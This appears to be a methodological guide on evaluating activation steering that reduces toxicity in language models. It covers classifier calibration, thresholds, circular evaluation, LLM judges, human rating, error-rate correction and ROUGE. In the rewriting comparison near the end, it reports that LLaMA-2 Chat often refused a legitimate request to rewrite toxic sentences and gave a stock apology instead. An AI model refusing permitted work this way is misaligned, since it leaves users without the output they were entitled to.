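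LLM judges have the same weakness, and their scores can be very different from a trained classifier's. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) used the base model Gemma2-2B to continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and graded the continuations in three ways. Their method, PID-AcT, builds each layer's steering vector partly from the differences left over at earlier layers.

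| Grader | Toxicity rate without steering | With PID-AcT | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-nlp RoBERTa classifier | 4.17% | 0.51% | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge | 13.42% | 2.90% | 4.6 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview as judge | 14.17% | 3.40% | 4.2 |

The reduction was large under all three graders, but its size depended on the grader. The paper presents the 8.2-fold reduction as holding for both the classifier and the judges, but the judges' figures give only about half that. The ranking of two rival methods also depended on the grader. ITI-C did better than the sequential version of Linear-AcT under the classifier (0.74% against 1.00%), but worse under the first judge (5.36% against 4.13%) and the second.

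For most steering experiments, a downloadable classifier such as s-nlp's is a sensible main measure of toxicity. It can score 250,000 continuations (25 for each of 10,000 prompts) with little compute, and other people can repeat the measurement exactly. A guard model or LLM judge with downloadable weights can then grade a random subset.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A toxicity score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of readers would find the text toxic, although the training data encourages that reading. According to Hanu, up to ten people rated each comment in the Jigsaw datasets as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say, and the toxicity label combines their ratings. A classifier trained on those labels may not accurately predict the share of raters who would call a new text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a Perspective score corresponds neither to the level of agreement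 among raters nor to severity.

If the label is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, it doesn't measure severity, so a mildly rude comment and a vicious one can both be labelled 0.7. Hanu warns that comments with swear words are likely to score as toxic whatever their tone, so a friendly joke that contains one may score higher than a politely worded threat.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the texts that it scores at 0.7, 70% really are toxic by some agreed standard. Calibration depends on the mix of texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If a score s is accurate for such a dataset, then in a collection where a share π of texts is toxic, the chance that a text with that score is toxic is

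p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

This assumes that toxic texts look alike in both collections, and that non-toxic texts do too. For s = 0.7, the formula gives a 70% chance that the text is toxic when half the texts are toxic, 21% when 10% are, and 5% when 2% are. Steering is meant to lower π, so if it works, a score of 0.7 is more likely to be a false alarm on steered text than on unsteered text. False alarms that steering doesn't remove make the relative reduction look smaller than it is.

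OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores calibrated to the likelihood that content matches a category. Calibration makes the scores easier to interpret, but scores that are accurate for one collection of texts may be very inaccurate for half-sentences from a steered base model.

### Thresholds and truncation

Because scores from different classifiers are on different scales, the same threshold can produce very different toxicity rates. Suppose classifier A scores five continuations at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and classifier B's scores are the squares of these (0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.09). Both rank the continuations identically, but with a threshold of 0.5, A gives a toxicity rate of 80% and B gives 40%.

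s-nlp's reported figures for its own classifier show the difference between ranking texts and labelling them. On test comments from the first Jigsaw competition, the classifier had a 0.98 chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, but its F1 score was only 0.76. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged comments that were toxic and the share of toxic comments that the classifier flagged. Unlike the ranking figure, F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a comment.

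Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 are both common, and Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often don't report their threshold. The evaluator should fix the threshold before looking at any steered text. One way to compare two classifiers is to choose thresholds at which both flag the same share of a separate set of unsteered continuations. Both classifiers then start from about the same toxicity rate, which makes the relative reductions they measure easier to compare.

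Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation does not mention, so truncation mainly affects longer outputs. A 20-token continuation is usually about 100 characters long and fits within the limit. A 200-token chatbot reply may run to 800 characters or more, and an insult in the last third would not affect the score. If steering makes the model open with a few polite sentences, they can push an insult past the limit and lower the measured toxicity without removing the insult. When the evaluator scores the prompt and continuation together, a long prompt also leaves less room for the continuation.

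The s-nlp classifier and Detoxify's "original" and "unbiased" models are based on standard BERT and RoBERTa models, which accept up to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. Their input may therefore include toxic passages that Perspective missed. Evaluators can split longer texts into pieces and keep the highest score, though this makes the result depend more on text length.

Smaller processing choices can also change the result. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM used Perspective's score for the first relevant passage of a continuation, while the RealToxicityPrompts study used the score for the whole text. HELM also counted identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once but still divided by five, so five copies of the same insult gave a toxicity rate of 20%. The RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code requires a score above 0.5.

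### When one classifier selects, labels and grades

In a steering experiment, researchers use toxicity labels to select prompts, sort texts into toxic and non-toxic sets for building the vector, choose a steering strength and grade the output. If the same classifier supplies all of these labels, its mistakes can count as successes. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and find it in much of the research that used Perspective.

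Suppose a classifier tends to flag harmless sentences that mention gay people, as early versions of Perspective did. Some of those sentences end up in the toxic set, so the difference between the two averages points partly away from insults and partly away from any mention of gay people. Steering along it suppresses both, and the classifier scores the steered text as less toxic whether it lost insults or mentions of gay people.

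In a hypothetical example, the classifier flags 60 of 1,000 unsteered continuations, of which 40 are insults and 20 are harmless mentions. After steering, it flags 32, made up of 30 insults and 2 harmless mentions. The reported reduction is 47%, but the number of insults fell by only 25%. Readers can't detect this gap from the classifier's scores, because it scored the harmless mentions as toxic too.

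The problem is most serious when the same classifier labels the steering data and grades the result, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend against using any tool for both. Choosing the steering strength with that classifier makes the problem worse, because the search favours the strength that benefits most from the classifier's errors. Using it to select prompts does less harm, since the steered and unsteered models receive the same prompts, but the result may then apply only to prompts that this classifier flags.

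### Adding a second classifier

The usual remedy is to grade the same continuations with a second classifier that was not used to build the vector or choose its strength. If the second classifier shows a much smaller reduction at a comparable threshold, the steering may have exploited errors in the first. The second classifier's result should then be the main one reported.

This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag the same text only 0.25% of the time. If they learned the same errors from the same data, the figure could be as high as 5%, in which case the second classifier would catch none of the first one's false flags.

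Toxicity classifiers often share training data. The s-nlp classifier and all three Detoxify models were trained on Jigsaw's competition datasets, whose labels largely follow the annotation scheme used for Perspective's training data. Detoxify is therefore a less independent check on a vector built with the s-nlp classifier than the different names suggest. A similar problem arises when Perspective grades a vector built from the Jigsaw comments and their human labels, even though Perspective didn't label those comments.

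*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) has this kind of overlap. They trained a small model on 2 million Jigsaw comments, used it to adjust the token probabilities of GPT-2 Large and graded the output with Perspective. They also rescored the output of earlier methods with the current version of Perspective and repeated the evaluation with a downloadable classifier, which gave the same relative results. Changes in Perspective are therefore unlikely to explain their findings. The second evaluation may also rule out shared errors, depending on where that classifier's labels came from.

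OpenAI's endpoint and LLM judges are probably more independent of the Jigsaw labels. OpenAI describes adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model. Some used the same sentence with either a demographic group, which made it hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. Training on such examples could reduce errors triggered by particular words.

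An LLM judge may be related to the model that wrote the text. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge continuations from Llama-3-8B. It rated 15.0% of the unsteered continuations toxic, while QVQ-72B-Preview, from a different developer, rated 15.8% toxic. The relationship doesn't seem to have made much difference there, but the evaluator should still choose a judge from another model family where possible.

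### What to record

Someone with the same continuations should be able to reproduce every score. For that, the evaluator needs to record:

- the classifier's full name, where the files came from, and the revision code or a copy of the weights (for a hosted service, the exact model name in the request);
- the date of scoring, for prompts and continuations separately if they differ;
- which score was used, such as toxicity, harassment or the highest of several;
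- the threshold, and whether a score exactly equal to it counts as toxic;
- the text that the classifier received, including whether the prompt was part of it, how long texts were cut or split, and what happened to duplicates and failed requests;
- for a guard model or LLM judge, the complete policy or prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for turning its answer into a label.

Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the continuations and their individual scores. With the continuations, others can rescore the experiment after a scoring service has changed or closed, which they couldn't do from a description of the old classifier alone.

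For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend a control set, a fixed group of texts that the maintainers rescore with each addition. If those scores change, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models too. A control set is also useful in any steering study that uses a hosted classifier over several weeks. A few hundred texts with a wide range of scores are enough to reveal a large change. Scoring steered and unsteered continuations in the same session, in mixed order, keeps a change from affecting only one group. With downloaded weights, the control set should get almost exactly the same scores every time. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a different file, library version or way of preparing the text.

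## Checking the classifier against human judgement

Using the same version of the classifier throughout makes its scores repeatable but doesn't correct its mistakes. The evaluator needs to know how often the classifier flags text that readers consider toxic (its true positive rate), how often it flags text they consider harmless (its false positive rate), and whether steering changes either rate.

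### Mistakes with known causes

A toxicity classifier learns which features of a comment predict a toxic label. Many of those features are single words, which don't reliably indicate what a sentence means.

**Identity terms.** People who insult a group usually name it, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite an early evaluation in which Jigsaw found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) still found the problem in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". They attribute this pattern to the thresholds they chose, because it disappeared when they repeated the test on the original study's results.

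Classifiers also tend to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) attributes this partly to crowdworkers who don't know the dialect and mislabel it as toxic in training data.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) looked for the same bias in scores of generated text, using tweets as prompts. Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 0.72 for prompts in African-American English and 0.59 for prompts in White-aligned English, while human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations. If all prompts within a dialect were equally risky, toxicity rates of 5.0% and 3.5% per continuation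 would produce those two probabilities. The human-rated sample, with 100 continuations per dialect, was too small to detect a difference of that size.

**Reclaimed slurs and counterspeech.** Members of a group may use a slur among themselves without hostility, and people who object to an insult often quote it. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged both kinds of text as toxic. Whether flagging a reclaimed slur in generated text is an error depends on the definition of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues argued that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed terms, but accepted that some applications would need a different rule.

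"People like you always need things explained twice" is an insult that contains no rude words. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise from background knowledge. Perspective can also miss explicit abuse in other languages. One study they cite found that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

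Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. The short continuations common in steering experiments make this lack of context worse. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that a hard cut-off can split the last word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which the classifier scores as toxic. When they sampled longer continuations and removed unfinished sentences, the automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings.

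### Classifier errors and reader disagreement

Readers disagree with each other about toxicity, so a mismatch between the classifier and one reader isn't necessarily the classifier's mistake. Researchers often measure agreement between readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when readers agree no more than expected by chance. Welbl and colleagues got 0.48 for toxicity across all their models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports 0.68 for the toxicity of single sentences and 0.86 for the sentences' sentiment.

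Some of this disagreement comes from unclear instructions. Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Two careful raters could therefore disagree by following different rules. Other disagreements would remain whichever rule raters followed. Welbl and colleagues mention sarcasm and expressions of political discontent, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect how they label borderline cases.

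The evaluator needs several ratings per text to separate classifier errors from disagreement among raters. If five raters all call a text harmless and the classifier flags it, the classifier has made a clear error. If the raters split three to two, either label is defensible, and the evaluator should report such texts separately. Comparing the classifier with a single rater also helps. Suppose individual raters disagree with the majority of the others on 12% of texts. A classifier that disagrees with the majority on 14% then agrees with it nearly as often as another rater does.

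### What raters found after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues showed in 2021 that human ratings and automatic scores can diverge once a method has removed most of the toxicity. They tested three methods on a base model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data. The second generated up to four continuations and chose among them with a separate classifier. The third was PPLM, which changes the model's activations and was also tested in the RealToxicityPrompts study. Together, the three methods lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

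At least three people rated the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per model version. Average human ratings fell roughly in line with average Perspective scores, so the reductions were real. But human ratings and Perspective scores diverged for continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. After the strongest interventions, raters considered most of these continuations harmless. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

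The calibration formula given earlier predicts some of this pattern for any imperfect classifier, because toxic texts have become rarer. The pattern still limits what we can conclude from very low scores. When most of the remaining flagged texts are harmless, a method can lower its score further just by making the model avoid certain subjects.

To see what harm this kind of avoidance does, Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods, including PPLM, to GPT-2 Medium and measured its perplexity on non-toxic tweets. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so a rise means the model has become worse at predicting that kind of text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

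The gap grew with the strength of the intervention. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English for the original model, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of GeDi, which adjusts token probabilities with a smaller model.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with the original model's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English, and all four methods tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overall loss of quality probably came from training the methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets.

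A toxicity score doesn't reveal this damage, because a model that changes the subject when prompted in a dialect may score as less toxic. Neither study tested difference-of-means steering, but a steering vector built from the same comments could have the same problem. The evaluator should therefore include harmless prompts that mention minority groups or use minority dialects.

### LLM judges against human labels

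LLM judges might avoid some of these mistakes because they can take more of a sentence's meaning into account, but researchers seldom check this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge validated it against human judgement.

Their own test used 521 sentences written by a language model, each rated by 15 people on a scale from 1 to 7. They tried 120 judge designs, combining ten models, four rating scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. On average, a design's mean toxicity rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean. Perspective's mean was 0.82 points below the human mean and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below. Some of the classifiers' gap arises because the comparison converts their estimates of the probability that a text is toxic into ratings from 1 to 7, as if they measured severity.

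The judges were less accurate on individual sentences, where 83% of the designs were off by more than half a point on average. The design also affected the results:

- Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Judges tended to rate toxicity too high on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint.
- More detailed prompts with examples reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points.
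- No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 came first under four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and as low as ninth under two others.
- Combining three judges based on different models reduced the average deviation by 35%.

Becker and colleagues tested one judge, GPT-5-mini, on 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already labelled for hate speech. Its labels differed from the human labels on 13.6% of the texts, mostly because it labelled harmless texts as hateful. The disagreement rate ranged from 6.2% for texts written by GPT-3.5 to 28.9% for texts written by OPT.

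Some of this variation arises because OPT produced a larger share of harmless texts, on which the judge made more mistakes. If the judge's error rates on each kind of text had been the same for every model, the disagreement rates would have been about 11% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for OPT. The rest of the gap suggests that OPT's text was harder for the judge to label. OPT is also the base model that Turner and colleagues steered.

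### Why steered text is a special case

If error rates depend on which model wrote the text, they may also depend on whether the model was steered. A steering vector built from toxic and non-toxic comments may mainly capture swear words and slurs, because these are among the clearest differences between the two sets. Steering with this vector could then remove the words the classifier relies on while leaving the hostile meaning.

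In this invented example, the evaluator generates 1,000 continuations with steering and 1,000 without. The classifier flags 95% of toxic texts that contain swear words or slurs, 35% of toxic texts that don't, and 5% of harmless texts.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts with swear words or slurs | 150 | 7 |
| Toxic texts without them | 50 | 79 |
| All toxic texts | 200 | 86 |
| Toxic texts that the classifier flags | 160 | 34 |
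| Harmless texts that the classifier flags | 40 | 46 |
| Observed toxicity rate | 20% | 8% |

Steering has removed most of the swearing but turned some of it into politer hostility. The classifier scores each kind of text exactly as before, but its true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.40 because most of the remaining toxic texts are politer hostility, which it usually misses.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a paper on using LLM judges to compare versions of an AI agent, distinguishes this change in the mix from a change in how the judge treats otherwise similar outputs. Steering could cause either. If it also made the text more cheerful, for example, the classifier might miss a slur that it would have caught in an angrier sentence. Either way, the evaluator needs a separate true positive rate for each condition.

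A small difference in a judge's error rates between two systems can reverse their ranking. In a worked example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new system's true pass rate is 2 percentage points higher than the old one's. But the judge is 3 points less likely to pass a good answer written in the new system's style, so the new system's measured pass rate is 0.25 points lower.

Steering can change the false positive rate too. The rate may fall if the steered model stops mentioning groups whose names trigger false positives, or rise if the model repeats harmless words that the classifier associates with abuse. The error rates therefore have to be estimated from human ratings of the models' actual continuations.

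### Rating a sample

The evaluator starts by sampling continuations separately from each condition. A simple random sample would contain few texts with high scores, so it makes sense to divide the continuations into score bands and sample from each band. Welbl and colleagues similarly chose extra high-scoring texts, then weighted the ratings to compensate. Rating high-scoring texts reveals false positives, but toxic texts that the classifier misses have low scores, so the lower bands need plenty of ratings too. Rating at most one continuation per prompt is the simplest way to keep the ratings independent.

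Raters should see steered and unsteered texts in mixed order, without knowing which is which. Welbl and colleagues showed their raters both the prompt and the continuation, and asked whether the continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt. This gives raters the context without counting an insult in the prompt against the model. The raters chose from "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". They could opt out of the task or alternate it with work that contained no toxic text. This is worth copying because reading abuse for hours is unpleasant.

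*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a steering study, included a small check of this kind. Two raters judged a sample of 60 continuations from Llama-3-8B under three conditions, without knowing which method had produced each text. Average human-rated toxicity fell 23%, from 0.240 without steering to 0.184 with the paper's method. Even with 60 texts in each condition, the difference would be only three or four texts, which could easily be due to chance.

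Wang and colleagues report that the raters agreed on toxicity 87% of the time. Raw agreement is hard to interpret when most texts are harmless. If each rater had called a random 21% of texts toxic, about the average rate in this study, they would still have agreed 67% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, since (0.87 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.6. Alpha or a similar measure makes this correction, and the evaluator should report it for each condition.

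The last step is to estimate the error rates, weighting each band by the number of continuations in it. This invented example has 10,000 steered continuations, a threshold of 0.5 and 200 ratings in each band.

| Score | Continuations | Rated | Rated toxic | Estimated toxic in the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 7,200 | 200 | 4 | 144 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2,000 | 200 | 37 | 370 |
| 0.5 or more | 800 | 200 | 86 | 344 |
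| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 127 | 858 |

The classifier flags 344 of an estimated 858 toxic texts, a true positive rate of 0.40, and 456 of 9,142 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 0.05. Without the weights, the true positive rate would have been 0.68, because the classifier flagged 86 of the 127 texts rated toxic, and the false positive rate would have been 0.24.

### Correcting the toxicity rate

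The classifier's observed toxicity rate includes the toxic texts it catches and the harmless texts it flags by mistake. If π is the true share of toxic texts, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

observed rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if TPR is greater than FPR, meaning the classifier does better than random guessing.

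Correcting the invented observed rates of 20% and 8% gives very different results depending on which error rates the evaluator uses for the steered text.

| | Unsteered | Steered, using unsteered error rates | Steered, using its own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed toxicity rate | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Corrected toxicity rate | 20% | 4% | 8.6% |
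| Reduction from the unsteered rate | – | 80% | 57% |

An evaluator who measured error rates only on unsteered text would report an 80% reduction when the true figure was 57%. Making no correction would be more accurate, since the observed rates give a 60% reduction. The uncorrected figure is close to the truth here only because missed insults and false positives happen to offset each other in the steered text. If the false positive rate on steered text were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the observed 8% would mean a true rate of 15.8% and a reduction of 21%.

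When the ratings come from the same continuations as the observed rate, the evaluator doesn't need the formula. The weighted ratings already give 858 toxic texts out of 10,000, or 8.6%. The correction is useful for a larger, unrated run under the same condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates for a different model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. Reusing them for a different value of α, the steering strength, requires the same assumption. Error rates measured at α = 1 may be wrong at α = 3, where more of the explicit abuse has disappeared.

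### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Corrected rates are less certain than observed ones because the error rates are also estimates. In the rating example, each toxic text in the lowest band represents 36 continuations. Finding four toxic texts among 200 is compatible with a true share of roughly 1% to 5% in that band. If the unsteered rate is exactly 20%, that uncertainty alone would allow a reduction anywhere from 46% to 61%. Rating more low-scoring texts would narrow the range.

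The corrected rate also becomes more uncertain as TPR and FPR get closer together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 1.3 points, compared with 2.9 points if the TPR is 0.40.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates for two conditions separately, using 48 labelled examples for each. The 95% interval for the difference was −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so these samples were too small to show which condition had the higher rate.

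The evaluator can get an interval by extending the bootstrap described earlier. Each repetition resamples the prompts to get a new observed rate, resamples the rated texts within each band to get new error rates, and applies the formula to these rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar procedure to study AI-written peer reviews. It set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below the false positive rate, because the formula would have given a negative share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the interval and a way to allocate the human labels that makes the interval narrower.

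Here too, resampling fails when a count is zero. If raters find no toxic texts that the classifier missed, every resample gives a true positive rate of 1. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* avoids this by drawing each error rate from a beta distribution, which allows for errors that the sample didn't contain. For a simple random sample with x misses among m toxic texts, the distribution for the miss rate has parameters x + ½ and m − x + ½. With no misses among 20 toxic texts, the upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate is still about 12%.

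## Checking that the output still follows the prompt: ROUGE and its alternatives

Human ratings can establish how many steered continuations are really toxic, but a harmless sentence about herons would pass that check even if the prompt was about a ladder. The evaluator therefore needs a separate measure of prompt adherence. ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share, works reasonably well when the model has to rewrite or summarise a text, but badly when it has to continue one. Its appeal is that it is free, fast and gives the same result every time.

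### How ROUGE counts shared words

The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Chin-Yew Lin published the method in 2004 for scoring automatic summaries. Every version compares the model's output with a second text and gives three numbers:

precision P = matches / (units in the output)

recall R = matches / (units in the comparison text)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The units are single words in ROUGE-1 and pairs of adjacent words in ROUGE-2. A repeated unit counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the comparison text. ROUGE-L also uses single words, but its number of matches is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

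Low precision means that the output contains a lot that isn't in the comparison text, and low recall means that it leaves out a lot of that text. When a paper reports "ROUGE" without further detail, the score is usually F1, but this is worth checking because a model can raise its recall just by writing more.

Suppose the prompt is "the neighbour parked across my drive again" and also serves as the comparison text. It has seven words, and the output "my drive my drive my drive" has six. "My" and "drive" each occur once in the prompt, so each counts only once, which gives two matches. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 4/13, or 0.31. The table gives F1 for this output and four others.

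| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so I left a polite note on his windscreen" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the heron is a wading bird with long legs" | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| "my drive my drive my drive" | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| "again the neighbour parked across my drive" | 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| "the neighbour parked across my drive again" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The polite note is the only sensible continuation, but it gets the lowest score because it shares no words with the prompt. The heron sentence scores higher only because it contains "the". ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are stricter about word order, but the note would still score zero. Removing common words such as "the" before scoring would reduce the heron sentence's score to zero too, and the continuation that repeats "my drive" would still score higher than both.

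### What the score means for each comparison text

When the output is compared with the prompt, ROUGE measures how much of the prompt the model repeats. A continuation is supposed to add something, so a score near 1 is bad, and no particular lower score is correct.

Toxic prompts make this worse. For the prompt "the idiot next door parked across my drive again", the continuation "the idiot never learns" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.31, and "the man never learns" has 0.15. Both are equally close to the subject, but replacing the insult halves the score. If steering stops the model from repeating toxic words, its overlap with toxic prompts will tend to fall even when adherence hasn't changed.

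When the reference is the unsteered output, the score measures how much steering changed the text, whether for better or worse. If the unsteered model wrote "so I called him a stupid pig", the polite note would score 0.38, while a copy of the insult would score 1.

Comparing steered with unsteered continuations is more useful on harmless prompts, where steering ideally changes very little. Even there, two random continuations of one prompt differ without any steering, so the evaluator needs the average overlap between pairs of unsteered continuations as a baseline. If that baseline is 0.15 and the average overlap between steered and unsteered continuations is 0.14, steering has added almost nothing to the ordinary variation. Always choosing the most probable token removes the random variation, but one changed word near the beginning can still alter everything after it.

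*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) compares steered and unsteered replies using a text-embedding model, which turns each reply into a vector. It subtracts the unsteered reply's vector from the steered one's and measures how similar the differences are across instructions. This tests whether a steering vector has a consistent effect across instructions, but not whether the replies still follow the prompt, since a steering vector that pushed every reply towards the same irrelevant topic could score well.

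When the task is to remove the toxicity from a sentence and keep its meaning, a person's rewrite of the same sentence is a natural standard for judging the output. A high score means the model kept and changed roughly what the person did.

When the reference is a human-written summary, ROUGE estimates how much of the content that the person chose to include also appears in the model's summary. Other choices may have been just as good. For example, NEWTS, a set of news articles for testing summaries, has two human summaries of each article, each focused on a different topic. A model's summary that covers the second topic well may score poorly against the human summary written for the first.

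### Rewriting a toxic sentence

Overlap suits rewriting because a good rewrite should keep most of the original words. Suppose that the toxic sentence is "the idiot next door parked across my drive again" and a person has rewritten it as "the neighbour parked across my drive again". These are the ROUGE-1 scores of three possible outputs:

| Output | Against the toxic sentence | Against the human rewrite |
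|---|---|---|
| The toxic sentence, unchanged | 1 | 0.75 |
| "my neighbour parked across my drive again" | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| "I cannot help with that request" | 0 | 0 |

When the reference is the toxic sentence, an unchanged copy gets the best possible score. Using the human rewrite as the reference ranks the outputs correctly, but the unchanged insult still scores only 0.11 below the good rewrite, so overlap is useful only alongside a toxicity score. If several people have rewritten the sentence, the evaluator can score the output against each version and keep the highest score, so that the result depends less on one person's wording.

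Real evaluations have the same problem when they use the toxic source as the comparison text. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) used prompt tuning to get language models to rewrite toxic sentences. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and optimises only vectors added to its input. They measured overlap with the source using BLEU, a precision-based metric related to ROUGE, and similarity of meaning using two embedding models. As a baseline, they included the toxic sentences unchanged. On one dataset, this baseline scored a perfect 1.000 on all three measures, with an average toxicity of 0.755. The human rewrites averaged 0.178 for toxicity and necessarily overlapped less with the source.

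At the opposite extreme, a model can remove all the toxicity by refusing the task. *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) compared several rewriting models on toxic text from a range of online platforms. The table shows three of them, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Non-toxic outputs | Fluent outputs | Embedding similarity | BERTScore | BLEU |
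|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 97.94 | 99.07 | 20.48 | 84.41 | 11.41 |
| ParaDetox | 67.86 | 91.14 | 82.17 | 96.51 | 29.13 |
| LLaMA-2, trained to explain and then rewrite | 95.94 | 98.42 | 58.05 | 88.22 | 59.33 |

LLaMA-2 Chat looks excellent if judged only on toxicity and fluency, but it often ignored the request to rewrite and produced a stock apology instead. Its low similarity and BLEU scores reflect this failure. ParaDetox, by contrast, stayed very close to the source because it often did little more than delete the strongest words, and almost a third of its outputs were still toxic.

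Khondaker and colleagues describe their BLEU scores as measuring the overlap between input and output, but ParaDetox, which changed the input least, has about half the BLEU score of the model that explained first. The scores would make more sense if they measured overlap with the target rewrites in the dataset instead. Readers can't interpret the scores with confidence without knowing which comparison was used.

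Steering researchers seem to rarely, if ever, compute ROUGE against a prompt or a human rewrite. Toxicity studies tend to measure other kinds of quality. Nguyen and colleagues report perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, perplexity of the model's own outputs, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Fereidouni and colleagues also use perplexity and MMLU. A good MMLU score shows that the steered model can still answer exam questions, but not that its continuations stay on topic. Turner and colleagues are an exception, because they report a relevance score alongside toxicity.

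Wang and colleagues had the reference texts needed for an overlap score. One of their datasets, also called ParaDetox, pairs each toxic sentence with three human rewrites, and they used such pairs to build steering vectors. But in their main results they report only toxicity, perplexity and a fluency grade. Leaving out ROUGE was reasonable if the steered model was continuing those sentences rather than rewriting them, but they didn't replace it with another check that the output followed the prompt.

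### Steered summaries

The fullest use of ROUGE in a steering study is on summaries. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, a paper published in conference proceedings in 2026, steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used three datasets:

- SAMSum, about 16,000 short messenger-style conversations, which the models had to summarise in one sentence;
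- NEWTS, 3,000 news articles, in three sentences;
- a collection of scientific papers averaging about 6,000 tokens, in ten sentences.

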